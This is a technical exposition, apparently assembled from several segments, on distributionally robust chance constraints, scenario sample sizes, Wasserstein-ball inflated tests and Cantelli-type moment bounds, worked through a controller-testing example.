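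As usual, tuning increases the number of scenarios needed. At a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1, a convex design with five decision variables needs about 8,700, compared with 5,134 for a fixed controller.

### Jiang and Guan's equivalence

The perturbed risk level comes from work on chance constraints, which require a design to satisfy its constraints with at least a given probability. In *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, Jiang and Guan (2013) considered a planner who has only historical data, not the true distribution. They proposed two sets that might contain the true distribution, a moment set and a divergence ball around an estimated density, such as the density of wind power at a wind farm. They expected the ball to give less cautious designs than the moment set.

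In the 2016 journal version, *Data-driven chance constrained stochastic program*, Jiang and Guan concentrate on the ball. They prove that a chance constraint that must hold for every distribution in the ball is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint at the centre with a perturbed risk level. A design that misses the perturbed level at the centre therefore also misses the target level for some distribution in the ball. A planner can keep using any existing method for ordinary chance constraints and change only the risk level. Jiang and Guan find the perturbed level by bisection for a general divergence and derive formulas for special cases.

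Their chi-square formula, which they prove for targets below 50%, agrees with the one in the table above. For the variation distance they obtain ε − r/2, because they define that distance without the factor ½ and their radius is twice the total variation. A user who copies the formula without checking the definition could halve the protection by mistake. For Kullback-Leibler they give

ε′ = 1 − inf over 0 < x < 1 of (e^(−r) x^(1−ε) − 1)/(x − 1).

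This formula looks different from the coin equation but gives the same ε′. At ε = 5% and r = 0.0413, the minimum is near x = 0.19 and gives ε′ = 1%.

Jiang and Guan also show that the extra caution disappears as historical data accumulate, because the ball can then shrink around the true distribution. Under the chi-square formula, the gap between ε and ε′ is close to √(r·ε(1−ε)) for small r. If r falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, the gap falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

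### Simulating from a fitted distribution when data are few

The plain scenario approach needs hundreds or thousands of draws from the true distribution. Lam and Li (2018), in *Sampling Uncertain Constraints under Parametric Distributions*, address the case where only a few dozen real observations exist but the user knows the family to which the distribution belongs, for example Gaussian with an unknown mean. Real data then determine a ball, and simulation supplies the scenarios:

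1. Estimate the family's D unknown parameters from the n data points by maximum likelihood.
2. Centre a chi-square ball on the fitted distribution. Its radius is the (1−β₁) quantile of the chi-square distribution with D degrees of freedom, divided by n. For large n, the ball contains the true distribution with probability close to 1−β₁.
3. Compute the perturbed risk level ε′ for this radius.
4. Simulate as many scenarios from the fitted distribution as a plain scenario bound requires for risk ε′ and confidence parameter β₂, and solve the design problem with them.

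The design then meets the target under the true distribution with confidence at least 1 − β₁ − β₂, again for large n. Here P is the fitted distribution and Q is the true one. Like any radius calibrated on data, this one does not cover changes in the true distribution after the data are collected.

Suppose the simulator fitted to 40 measured factories had two unknown parameters. With β₁ = 5%, the radius is 5.99/40 = 0.15, just inside the break-even radius of 0.16. The 1,375 passes therefore certify a risk of at most 5% across the population of factories, but with a confidence of about 95% instead of 1 − 10⁻⁶. Setting β₁ to 10⁻⁶ as well would raise the radius to 0.69 and the number of passes needed to about 4,300. Both figures rely on a large-sample approximation far out in its tail, which is hardly justified with only 40 factories unless the approximation is exact for the family, as it is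 for a Gaussian with only its mean unknown.

Lam and Li's 2019 follow-up, *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, also advises how to divide the error allowance between β₁ and β₂. Reducing β₂ requires few extra simulated scenarios, but reducing β₁ requires many more because it enlarges the ball and lowers ε′. A user who needs high confidence is therefore better off making β₂ small and leaving most of the allowance to β₁.

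In the 2018 paper, Lam and Li prefer chi-square to Kullback-Leibler, and the exact calculation supports that choice, although the two inequalities they compare overstate its advantage. For chi-square they use q ≤ p + √(r·p), which is nearly exact when p is small. For Kullback-Leibler they use Pinsker's inequality, q ≤ p + √(r/2), which is very loose for rare events. At a radius of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality adds 7 percentage points, so no test could certify a 5% target, whereas the exact calculation requires only 547 passes. With 80 data points, ten parameters and β₁ = 5%, the matching radii are 0.23 for chi-square and half that for Kullback-Leibler. The perturbed risk levels for a 5% target are then 0.78% and 0.20%, so the Kullback-Leibler ball needs about four times as many simulated scenarios.

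In the 2019 experiments, Lam and Li drew new data 1,000 times for each problem and computed the risk of each resulting design under the true distribution. One problem had ten decision variables and a linear constraint with Gaussian coefficients whose means were unknown. The target risk was 5%, with β₁ = 5% and β₂ = 0.1%. The scheme used 80 real observations and 2,887 simulated scenarios, while the plain scenario approach would have needed 447 real observations.

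The designs met the target by a wide margin. Their average risk was 0.11%, and 95% of them had a risk below 0.3%. This caution made their objective value about 10% worse than that of a robust optimisation method that exploited the Gaussian form exactly and had an average risk of 1.8%. When the coefficients followed exponential distributions instead, the robust method had to rely on a crude approximation, and the two methods performed almost identically, with average risks just under 0.5%.

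A two-stage variant called FAST first uses a few scenarios to find a design, then uses more to move it towards a design known to be safe. It cut the simulated scenarios in the Gaussian problem from 2,887 to 1,079, with a slightly worse objective value. On a harder problem with three simultaneous constraints, its average risk was 2.3%, but the 95th percentile was 5.6%. At least one run in twenty therefore missed the 5% target, which is about as many as the guarantee allows.

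The scheme also needs many simulated scenarios when there are very few data points relative to the number of parameters. For a ten-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean, ten decision variables and five data points, the perturbed risk level fell to 0.0066%, and the scheme needed 285,601 scenarios. With ten data points, it needed 40,081. Lam and Li recommend it for families with a moderate number of parameters.

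### Sampling from somewhere other than the centre

Those counts assume that the user simulates from the fitted distribution. Lam and Li prove that no other sampling distribution needs fewer scenarios when the ambiguity set is a full divergence ball. Their proof treats the problem as a hypothesis test, with p as the false-alarm rate and q as the power. The worst failure event consists of the cases where the ratio Q/P is highest, and the best sampling distribution is the hardest to distinguish from the members of the set.

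If the user knows that the true distribution belongs to the family, the set shrinks to the members of the family inside the ball, and the centre may no longer be the best sampling distribution. Lam and Li show this with a Gaussian of variance 1 whose mean lies between −1 and 1. They suppose that a design has a 5% risk under the sampling distribution and compute the highest risk that any such failure event could have under a member of the set.

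| Sampling distribution | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 (the centre) | 26.0% |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 | 11.6% |
| Equal mixture of Gaussians with means −1 and 1, variance 1 | 9.95% |

The density-ratio bound explains the last row. Each of the two extreme Gaussians makes up half of the mixture, so its density is at most twice the mixture's everywhere. The same limit holds for Gaussians with means in between. With M = 2, a 5% risk under the mixture therefore becomes at most 10% under any of these Gaussians.

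Mixtures of this kind also reduce the large counts above. Lam and Li spread the simulated means over a sphere around the estimate, which lowered the number of scenarios from 285,601 to 83,649 with five data points and from 40,081 to 25,621 with ten. A modeller who is unsure of a simulator's settings can apply the same idea by varying them between runs instead of fixing them at their best estimates.

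### When the bounds are tight

For a full ball, the worst-case risks in the first table are exact. Some distribution in the ball reaches each of them whatever the shape of the failure event B, so knowing that shape cannot improve them. The scenario bound for p is also exact for a fixed controller whose risk equals ε′ and for a fully supported convex problem, so any improvement has to come from knowing more about Q.

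Such knowledge can matter a great deal, because few physical changes would produce the worst distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball. That distribution multiplies the probability of every failing case by the same factor, which leaves a jump in density at the boundary between failing and passing. Suppose the controller fails when the sensor delay exceeds some threshold, delays are Gaussian, and deployment can only shift their mean. At the break-even radius of 0.041, the mean can shift by at most 0.29 standard deviations, which raises the risk from 1% to 2.1%, compared with 5% under the worst distribution in the ball. The risk reaches 5% only at a radius of 0.23, more than five times as large.

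Once Q is restricted in this way, the shape of the failure event matters too. In the earlier example of a Gaussian whose mean lies between −1 and 1, a user might sample from the centre and find a risk of 5%. If the design fails only for high values, the risk can rise to 26%. If it fails equally for very high and very low values, the risk can rise only to 17%, because a shift towards one side makes failures on the other side rarer. If failures depend only on friction, which is independent of the delay, a shift in the delay leaves the risk at 5%. The general bound has to allow for the first case because it must hold before the user knows which design the scenarios will produce.

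For Wasserstein balls, p and r alone do not determine the worst case, which also depends on how much probability P places near the boundary of B. This is because, as Lam and Li point out, a Wasserstein ball enlarges the failure event instead of tightening the risk level.

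## Wasserstein and Prohorov balls: testing a neighbourhood of every scenario

Distributions in a Wasserstein or Prohorov ball can shift the cases, so the user has to test around each scenario. A scenario passes an inflated test only if the controller meets its requirement in every model within the inflation distance R of that scenario.

Let p_R be the inflated risk, the probability under P that a new model fails the inflated test. For a fixed controller and a fixed R, inflated tests are independent trials, so the same counting rule applies. If the controller passes all 1,375 inflated tests, p_R is at most 1% at β = 10⁻⁶.

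### Pairing sampled cases with deployed ones

Erdoğan and Iyengar (2005), in *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems*, restate a method for Prohorov balls that they introduced a year earlier. They draw scenarios from the distribution P at the centre of a ball of radius r and require the constraint to hold at every point within r of each scenario.

Their proof uses a theorem of Strassen and Dudley. If two distributions lie within Prohorov distance r of each other, the theorem provides a coupling in which the paired cases are more than r apart with probability at most r. Take such a pair, with ξ from P and ξ′ from Q, and suppose the controller fails in ξ′. Either ξ′ lies within R of ξ, in which case ξ fails the inflated test, or the two cases are more than R apart. The risk q under Q therefore satisfies

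q ≤ p_R + Prob[d(ξ, ξ′) > R].

With R = r, the last term is at most r, so the design meets the target ε for every distribution in the ball if p_r ≤ ε − r. As with a total variation ball, r is subtracted from ε, and no number of passes is enough when r = ε.

For a convex problem with d decision variables, Erdoğan and Iyengar give the sample size

N ≥ (2/(ε−r)) · [d ln(2/(ε−r)) + ln(1/β)] + 2d.

With five variables, ε = 5%, r = 0.04 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 8,072 scenarios. It predates the exact binomial tail, which needs only 2,334 for the same perturbed risk level of 1%. The paper also gives a bound that covers every design satisfying the inflated constraints, not just the optimal one. This bound replaces d with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexibly the constraints can separate cases, which can reportedly be orders of magnitude larger.

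The probability and the distance can be different numbers. If the controller passes all 1,375 inflated tests, the 5% target holds for any Q in which at most 4% of the cases move farther than R. Those 4% can move anywhere, including to kinds of model that P never produces.

### Infinitely many constraints, and a way to avoid them

Each inflated constraint represents infinitely many ordinary ones, which sometimes reduce to a single constraint. For example, if the requirement is a·ξ ≤ b, where a depends linearly on the design, the worst point in a Euclidean ball of radius R raises the left-hand side by R‖a‖. The user then solves a convex problem with the constraint a·ξ + R‖a‖ ≤ b for each scenario. The design loses performance because it must keep a·ξ at least R‖a‖ below b.

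Other requirements have no such formula. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, call the inflated problem intractable in general and propose replacing it with a problem that has only N ordinary constraints. This works because they use a different ambiguity set, the density-ratio set from the previous section with C in place of M. No distribution in this set can produce a case that is impossible under P, even one very close to a scenario. Their method therefore can't replace the inflated test when the simulator is slightly wrong everywhere.

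They derive the sample size by imagining a filter. Keeping each draw from P with probability Q(ξ)/(C·P(ξ)) leaves draws from Q, and on average one draw in C survives. A controller that passes in all n draws also passes in the surviving ones, so n only has to be large enough for N of them to survive with high probability. Nobody has to run the filter, and a simple sufficient choice is

n ≥ max{2C² ln(1/β₂), 2CN},

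where β₂ is the probability that too few survive. For a fixed controller with C = 5, a 5% target and β = 10⁻⁶ split equally between the two steps, this gives 2,830 draws. Madhusudanarao and Singh also optimise the split between the two terms, which lowers the number to 2,021. The inequality q ≤ C·p from the previous section needs only 1,375. It is also safer for a design optimised on the scenarios, since the best design for all n draws need not be the best design for the survivors, and the convex scenario bound applies only to the latter.

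Their result on where to sample is more useful. If the true distribution is one of a finite list, the best sampling distribution gives each case a probability proportional to its highest probability on the list. For example, if long sensor delays have a probability of either 10% or 20%, sampling them with probability 18.2% reduces C from 2 to 1.1 and the number of passes needed for a 5% target from 546 to 297.

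### From the Prohorov ball to the Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball limits how far cases move on average. Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on how many of them move far. If the average distance between paired cases is at most r, no more than a share r/R of the pairs can be farther apart than R, since otherwise those pairs alone would push the average above r. For a type-p ball, the same reasoning applies to the average of d^p. Combined with the coupling argument, this gives

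q ≤ p_R + r/R for type 1, and q ≤ p_R + (r/R)^p for type p.

For a type-∞ ball the extra term disappears once R ≥ r, because no case moves farther than r.

In the running example, 1,375 inflated passes certify a risk of 1%, which leaves 4 percentage points of the 5% target for the extra term. The target therefore holds up to r = 0.04R for a type-1 ball and up to r = 0.2R for a type-2 ball. If the controller passes whenever the sensor delay changes by up to 10 ms (R = 10 ms), these radii are 0.4 ms and 2 ms. For type ∞, the certified risk is still 1% at r = 10 ms.

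The table illustrates what this requires of the controller. It gives the smallest R at which 1,375 inflated passes cover each of two shifts from the earlier comparison of distances.

| Shift in the sensor delays | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 ms delay becomes 52 ms | 5 ms | 3.2 ms | 2 ms |
| The 50 ms delay rises from 10% to 20% of cases | 100 ms | 63 ms | 40 ms |

The first shift lies outside every Kullback-Leibler ball, but a modest inflation covers it. The second shift only reweights the scenarios. A type-1 Wasserstein ball covers it only if a controller facing a 10 ms delay would still pass at 110 ms, whereas a Kullback-Leibler ball covers it with 1,485 ordinary passes.

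A larger R also reduces the number of passes needed. For a type-1 ball and a 5% target, R = 21r requires 5,796 passes, R = 25r requires 1,375 and R = 100r requires 339. At R = 20r or below, no number of passes is enough. The user can save computing time by choosing a larger R, but only if the controller has enough margin to pass the test at that R.

*Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) adapts the inflated test to data from a changing source. Yan, Parise and Bitar assume a known upper bound on the type-1 distance between distributions k time steps apart, and give each sample its own inflation distance so that older samples can get larger neighbourhoods. They argue that a single distance based on the worst discrepancy would probably be too conservative.

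Let ρᵢ be the largest possible distance between the distribution that produced sample i and the current one, and let Rᵢ be that sample's inflation distance. By Markov's inequality, a fixed controller whose current risk exceeds ε passes the inflated test on sample i with probability at most 1 − ε + ρᵢ/Rᵢ. An old sample therefore helps only if Rᵢ > ρᵢ/ε, which makes this bound less than one. If delays can drift by 0.01 ms a day and the target ε is 5%, the inflation distance must exceed 0.2 ms for yesterday's sample and 20 ms for one from 100 days ago.

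### What Markov's inequality gives away

The r/R bound treats every case within R of a failure as if it had already failed. An exact calculation charges for the distance each case still has to travel. Let m(ξ) be the distance from ξ to the nearest failing case, with m = 0 if the controller already fails in ξ, and let (x)₊ be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any pair in the coupling, the indicator of a failure in ξ′ is at most

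d(ξ, ξ′)/R + (1 − m(ξ)/R)₊,

because a failing ξ′ must be at least m(ξ) away from ξ. Averaging over the pairs gives, for a type-1 ball,

q ≤ r/R + E[(1 − m(ξ)/R)₊],

where E is the average under P. This holds for every R. By linear-programming duality, the smallest value over all R is the exact worst-case risk. The distribution that attains it, or comes arbitrarily close, uses up the allowed movement on the cases nearest to failure.

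If we replace (1 − m/R)₊ with 1 whenever m ≤ R, we get the r/R bound again. A case with m = R/2 then counts as a whole failure, whereas the exact formula counts it as half of one.

How much the simpler bound overstates the added risk depends on where the cases lie. If the near misses are evenly spread, the probability of being within a small distance R of failure is p + cR. The simpler bound is then lowest at R = √(r/c), where it equals p + 2√(cr). The exact worst case is p + √(2cr), so the simpler bound overstates the added risk by about 41%.

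But if the user knows only that p_R ≤ 1%, the simpler bound cannot be improved. P might put 1% of the models in failure and all the others just beyond R, and a distribution in the ball could then move a further share r/R of the models into failure.

A user with a fixed controller can recover some of the loss by certifying the average in the exact formula directly, because the Chernoff bound for failure counts also applies to averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose 5 of the 1,375 models lie halfway to the chosen R and all the others lie beyond it. Those 5 models count as 2.5 failures instead of 5, and the certified limit falls from about 2.0% to 1.6%, before adding r/R.

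### Designs tuned on the scenarios

So far the controller has been fixed. For a design chosen with the scenarios, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* replaces the count of inflated failures with the adversarial complexity. This is the number of scenarios that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The finished design fails somewhere in the scenario's neighbourhood of radius R.
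- One of the points used for that scenario in the design problem lies exactly on the boundary between passing and failing.
- The design fails at one of those points.

The certificate covers the full neighbourhood whether the user designs with the scenarios alone or adds a finite number of shifted copies of each. The complexity-based bound ε(k) limits p_R, where k is the adversarial complexity. With confidence 1−β, the risk in deployment is then at most ε(k) + r/R for every distribution in the type-1 ball at once, even one that someone picks after seeing the design.

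Yan and colleagues' guarantee requires the user to fix in advance the minimum share of inflated tests that a design must pass. The adversarial complexity needs no such threshold, so a user can certify an ordinary design after the fact, however many inflated tests it fails. If a tuned controller has complexity 5 at inflation distance R, then ε(5) is about 2.1%, and the 5% target still holds for r up to 0.029R.

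The theorem covers convex problems, including those that allow violations at a penalty. It assumes that, for any design, a point used in the design problem has zero probability of landing on the boundary. Continuous distributions usually satisfy this, but a distribution with only two possible delays may not.

Counting k requires checking the whole neighbourhood of each scenario, which can be harder than solving the design problem. One method is to compute the distance from each scenario to the nearest failing case. The count for any R is then the number of distances below R. For a prediction band with straight edges, finding each distance requires solving two small convex problems. For more complicated boundaries, the search may be non-convex, and the user may have to check a grid of points instead.

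A grid can miss a failure and make k too low, so a certificate based on a grid is only approximate. The grid also grows quickly with the number of uncertain parameters, and testing ten values for each of six parameters takes a million simulator runs per scenario. If the simulator returns a safety score that changes by at most L per unit of distance, one run per scenario is enough, because a score of at least LR at the scenario guarantees a pass throughout the neighbourhood.

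### Choosing the inflation distance

The radius r describes how far the distribution may shift, while R is used only in the proof, and the bound is valid for any value of R. Raising R reduces r/R but puts more scenarios within distance R of a failure. Suppose the tuned controller has complexity 0 at R = 10 ms and 5 at R = 20 ms. With r = 0.4 ms, the bound is 1.2% + 4% = 5.2% at R = 10 ms and 2.1% + 2% = 4.1% at R = 20 ms. With r = 0.1 ms, the bounds are 2.2% and 2.6%, so the smaller R gives the lower bound.

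A user who tries several distances and reports the best result is more likely to report a bound that is wrong. To compensate, they can divide β by the number of distances tried. With 1,375 scenarios and complexity 0, correcting for 30 distances loosens the bound by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* illustrates the choice with 500 points drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1. The design is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, and a new point violates the design if it falls outside the hull. With r = 0.001, β = 0.001 and 30 candidate distances, the lowest bound was 20.9%, at R = 0.023.

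Two shifted distributions from the ball show how conservative the bound is. Moving the outermost part of the disc's probability to its rim gave a risk of 7.2%, and moving the points just inside the hull to just outside it gave 11.8%. The second shift is close to the exact worst case for this hull, because it uses all the movement the ball allows on points that were already near the hull's boundary.

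The formulas for evenly spread near misses explain part of the gap between 11.8% and 20.9%. A thin layer of thickness t inside the hull holds a probability of about 2t, so c is about 2. The exact worst case then adds 6.3 percentage points to the risk under P, while the simpler bound adds 8.9, so Markov's inequality accounts for less than 3 of the 9 points. Most of the rest comes from bounding p_R with high confidence from only 500 points. With 2,000 points, r = 0.0001 and β = 0.0001, the bound fell to 6.6%, compared with 3.7% for the more damaging of the two shifts.

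### What robust training costs in a regression problem

The same work fits five prediction bands to 500 synthetic points generated by adding noise to a curve. A band fails on a point that lies outside it. The adversarial region around each point is a disc whose radius varies with position and is at most 0.05. Three of the fits use extra copies of each point during training. The penalty for leaving points outside the band is either high or low. The intervals hold at β = 10⁻⁴.

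| Points used in training | Penalty | Half-width of band | Risk without movement | Adversarial complexity | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | High | 0.377 | 0–5.5% | 24 | 1.6–11% |
| Data only | Low | 0.200 | 1.3–9.9% | 67 | 7.2–22% |
| Data and four points on each disc's edge | High | 0.426 | At most 3.9% | 7 | 0–5.5% |
| Data and four points on each disc's edge | Low | 0.247 | At most 11% | 32 | 2.5–13% |
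| Data and four points at 1.5 times the disc's radius | High | 0.460 | At most 4.4% | 4 | At most 4.4% |

With the high penalty, adding points on the edges of the discs widened the band by 13% and halved the upper limit on the adversarial risk. Placing the extra points farther out widened the band by another 8% and lowered the limit from 5.5% to 4.4%. These increases in width are modest, but they depend on how many data points lie near the edge of the band.

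The last column bounds the probability, under the original distribution, that a point's disc reaches outside the band. It does not bound the risk under a shifted distribution. To get that bound, the user would have to repeat the count with discs of one fixed radius R and add r/R, where r is the size of the shift. At R = 0.05, even a shift of r = 0.001 would add 2 percentage points.

### Electric vehicles as a shared battery

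*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies the r/R bound to a car park whose electric vehicles serve as a shared battery. The manager stores energy for local households and trades with a retailer. Each scenario gives the energy lost to departing vehicles and the storage capacity at each of 12 time steps. A schedule fails if it relies on more storage than is available or holds too little energy to cover the losses.

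They generated the scenarios synthetically, with Gaussian losses and uniformly distributed capacities, and added six perturbed copies of each scenario for the robust design. With r = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁵, they tried 30 inflation distances R between 0.003 and 0.25, assigning a thirtieth of β to each. The ratio r/R falls from 33% to 0.4% over this range.

The certificate was tested on 40 perturbations of the nominal distribution, each scaled to fit inside the ball, with 10,000 cases drawn from each. The test covered schedules based on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scenarios. The robust schedule's average failure rate stayed below its certified limit at every sample size. An ordinary schedule failed much more often under the same shifts, and its failure rate exceeded the limit certified for the robust schedule at 2,000 scenarios.

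Pantazis and colleagues are inconsistent about the centre of the ball. They define the ball around the distribution that generates the training data, but their theorem statement uses the symbol for an estimated distribution, and a later remark centres the ball on the empirical one. Only the first version fits the proof, which takes its bound from *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, where the centre is the generating distribution. A ball of radius 0.001 around the empirical distribution would also exclude the generating distribution, because each scenario has 24 components and a fresh draw typically lies more than 0.5 from the nearest of 2,000 training scenarios.

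The experiment is a weak test of the certificate for two reasons. First, the bound applies to each distribution in the ball, but the reported figure is an average over 40 distributions, which can stay below the limit even if some of them exceed it. Second, a random perturbation seldom concentrates on the cases closest to failure, as the worst distribution would.

The ball is also very small. If all 24 components shift equally, a distance of 0.001 allows each to shift by about 0.00014, or 0.14% of the standard deviation of the losses. Pantazis and colleagues treat the radius as a setting that an operator would calibrate from past variability.

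Unlike the experiment, the general algorithm adds scenarios or raises the penalty if the best certificate misses the target, then tries all the distances again. Each round adds another chance of a false certificate, so β has to be divided among the rounds as well as the distances.

### Exact programs for a ball around the data

The exact formula also leads to a design method, usually with the ball centred on the data. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) proves that, for a type-1 ball of radius r around N data points, a design meets the risk limit ε for every distribution in the ball if and only if the εN smallest distances from the data points to failure add up to at least rN. The test uses the smallest distances because moving the nearest points makes a share ε of the cases fail with the least total movement.

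With 1,375 models and a 5% target, the test adds up the 68 smallest distances and three quarters of the 69th, since 5% of 1,375 is 68.75. If the controller passes every inflated test at distance R, each distance is at least R and the test holds up to r = 0.05R. This is slightly more than the 0.04R from the r/R bound, and the difference grows when most of the nearest models lie well beyond R.

The two radii cover different things, however. The r/R bound includes a separate allowance of 1 percentage point for sampling error, so its whole radius is available for the shift. The radius around the data must also cover the distance between the data and P. In the electric-vehicle study, that distance alone is several hundred times the radius that Pantazis and colleagues allow for the shift. The exact program is less conservative about the distributions in its ball, but it may need a far larger ball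 when there are many uncertain parameters. Its advantage is clearest when a case has one or two components or when the user has a great deal of data.

The exact program can also be much harder to solve. A design may fail at some data points, and each of these contributes a distance of zero to the sum. Solving the program includes choosing which points these are, so even with linear constraints it is generally a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each point. In the worst case, its solution time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. An inflated scenario program with linear constraints needs no binary variables because it requires the design to pass throughout every neighbourhood, and it remains convex with thousands of scenarios. For a finished controller, the exact test is no longer harder, because both methods need only the distance from each scenario to the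 nearest failure. The exact test then only requires sorting these distances and computing a sum.

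## Moment sets: replacing the sample count with a safety margin

A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, including many whose cases P never produces, so passing on models sampled from P cannot certify a controller for the whole set. In the earlier comparison of distances, P had delays of 10 and 50 ms, and the moment-matched distribution had delays of 2 and 26 ms. A controller that fails only between 20 and 30 ms has zero risk under P and a 50% risk under the moment-matched distribution. It would pass every model sampled from P, whether there were 1,375 or a million. No finite multiple of zero reaches 50%, so no perturbed risk level exists.

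Testing a neighbourhood of each scenario works, but the controller must pass over a wide range of delays. If two distributions of a single number share a mean and a standard deviation σ, pairing their cases independently shows that their type-2 Wasserstein distance is at most √2·σ, which is 17 ms for the delays. With 1,375 inflated passes and a 5% target, the inflation distance must then be 85 ms, so the controller has to pass at every delay up to 135 ms. A direct argument from the mean and standard deviation requires it to pass only up to 66 ms.

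### Cantelli's inequality

The direct argument replaces the pass/fail result with a safety margin s, a number that is positive when the controller passes and zero or negative when it fails. For a controller that fails at delays of T or more, the margin can be T minus the delay. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the margin in deployment, and let v = m/σ. Cantelli showed in 1928 that, for positive v,

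risk ≤ 1/(1 + v²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Define Z = (m − s)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The controller fails exactly when Z ≥ v. In that event 1 + vZ is at least 1 + v², so the quantity

[(1 + vZ)/(1 + v²)]²

is at least 1. It is never negative, so its mean is at least the probability of failure. Expanding the square gives a mean of (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², which equals 1/(1 + v²).

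Equality holds only if the squared quantity is 1 in every failing case and 0 in every other case. Only one distribution satisfies this, in which the margin is 0 with probability 1/(1 + v²) and m + σ/v otherwise. This distribution has the right mean and variance, so no better bound can exist without further information.

The mean margin must therefore be at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations to meet a target ε for every distribution with these moments. For a 5% target, this is √19, or about 4.36. At this minimum, the worst-case distribution has 5% of the margins at exactly zero and the other 95% slightly above the mean.

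### What knowledge of the shape saves

Much of this requirement comes from allowing two-point distributions. If the margin has a unimodal (single-peaked) distribution, the bound falls to four ninths of Cantelli's for the risk levels that matter here. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) derives this by adding a constant to the variable, applying a known two-sided inequality for unimodal distributions, and choosing the constant that gives the smallest bound. The required margin becomes √(4/(9ε) − 1) standard deviations.

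The next table gives the smallest mean margin, in standard deviations, under several assumptions. The rows for symmetric distributions use bounds that Ion and colleagues collect.

| Distribution of the margin in deployment | 5% target | 1% target | 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 |
| Symmetric | 3.16 | 7.07 | 22.4 |
| Unimodal | 2.81 | 6.59 | 21.1 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 2.11 | 4.71 | 14.9 |
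| Gaussian | 1.645 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

At a 5% risk target, a user who knows only the two moments needs 2.65 times the Gaussian margin. At 0.1%, the factor is about ten, and assuming unimodality reduces the required margin by only a third. Two moments only weakly constrain the probability of rare events, so this method suits moderate risk targets.

Mercadier and Strobel compared the unimodal bound with daily stock returns from 1,748 firms. In more than 21 million rolling windows, the observed 1% loss never exceeded the bound of 6.59 standard deviations. This is a mild test, because they computed the loss and the standard deviation from the same window. A safety certificate also has to hold if the standard deviation rises after the sample period.

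### Two controllers with the same clean record

Suppose one controller fails at delays of 60 ms or more and another at delays of 70 ms or more. Both pass in all 1,375 models from P, whose delays never exceed 50 ms. The delays have a mean of 14 ms and a standard deviation of 12 ms, so the margins between the mean and the failure thresholds are 46 and 56 ms. Cantelli's inequality, which doesn't use the test results, bounds the risks by 6.4% and 4.4%. Only the second controller meets the 5% target for the whole moment set.

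The worst distribution for the first controller is much like P, but its long delay is longer and somewhat rarer. The delay is 60 ms with probability 6.4% and 10.9 ms otherwise.

A wrong assumption about the distribution's shape can be dangerous. To meet the target for every distribution with these moments, the controller must pass at all delays below 66.3 ms. The limit drops to 47.7 ms for unimodal delays and to 33.7 ms for Gaussian delays. But P has two separate peaks, so a user who assumed a single peak could accept a controller that fails at delays of 48 ms or more, which would fail in 10% of the cases from P.

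This calculation is easy because the margin is linear in the delay. When friction and delay affect the margin nonlinearly, their moments do not determine its mean and variance. The user can then look for a nonnegative quadratic function of the uncertain quantities that is at least 1 wherever the controller fails. The mean of this function bounds the risk and depends only on the first two moments. Finding such a function requires knowing where the controller fails, including in regions that P never samples. Alternatively, the user can make a claim about the margin itself, for example that it will average at least 56 ms in deployment with a standard deviation of at most 12 ms. That claim needs evidence from deployment or from physics.

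### Linear constraints and estimated moments

For a design problem with one linear requirement a·ξ ≤ b, Cantelli's inequality gives an exact replacement. If ξ has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the requirement holds with probability at least 1−ε for every such distribution if and only if

a·μ + √(1/ε − 1)·√(aᵀΣa) ≤ b.

When a and b depend linearly on the design, this is a convex constraint that standard solvers handle efficiently, and it involves no scenarios. In exchange, the design must leave a buffer equal to the second term. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, credit El Ghaoui and co-workers with pioneering this approach for known means and covariances. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006) also treated sets with more structure, such as radial symmetry, unimodality or independence, which allow a smaller buffer.

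The formula assumes exact moments. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, let both the moments and the form of the distribution vary. The moments stay within the tolerances described earlier, γ₁ for the shift of the mean and γ₂ for the spread around the old mean.

For a single margin, Cantelli's inequality shows what the tolerances cost. If the mean falls by δ estimated standard deviations, the variance around the new mean can be at most γ₂ − δ² times the estimate. The estimated mean margin, in estimated standard deviations, must therefore be at least

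δ + √(1/ε − 1)·√(γ₂ − δ²)

for every δ up to √γ₁. The largest value is √(γ₂/ε) if γ₁ is at least εγ₂, and otherwise it occurs at δ = √γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.1, the requirement rises from 4.36 to 4.65, and the controller must pass at delays up to 70 ms. The looser tolerances from the earlier example, 0.12 and 1.9, raise it to 6.16, or 88 ms.

More data can justify smaller tolerances, but the requirement never drops below 4.36, even if the true distribution is Gaussian. Data can bound the variance only with some assumption about the tails. For example, if one model in a million has a delay of 12 seconds, the variance of the delays roughly doubles, but 1,375 draws will miss such models more than 99.8% of the time.

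### Several requirements at once

A controller usually has to satisfy several requirements together, and the simplest approach is to divide the allowed risk among them. With ten requirements and a 5% target, each gets 0.5%, and its mean margin must be 14.1 standard deviations instead of 4.36. Hanasusanto and colleagues note that this division can be very wasteful when the requirements tend to fail together.

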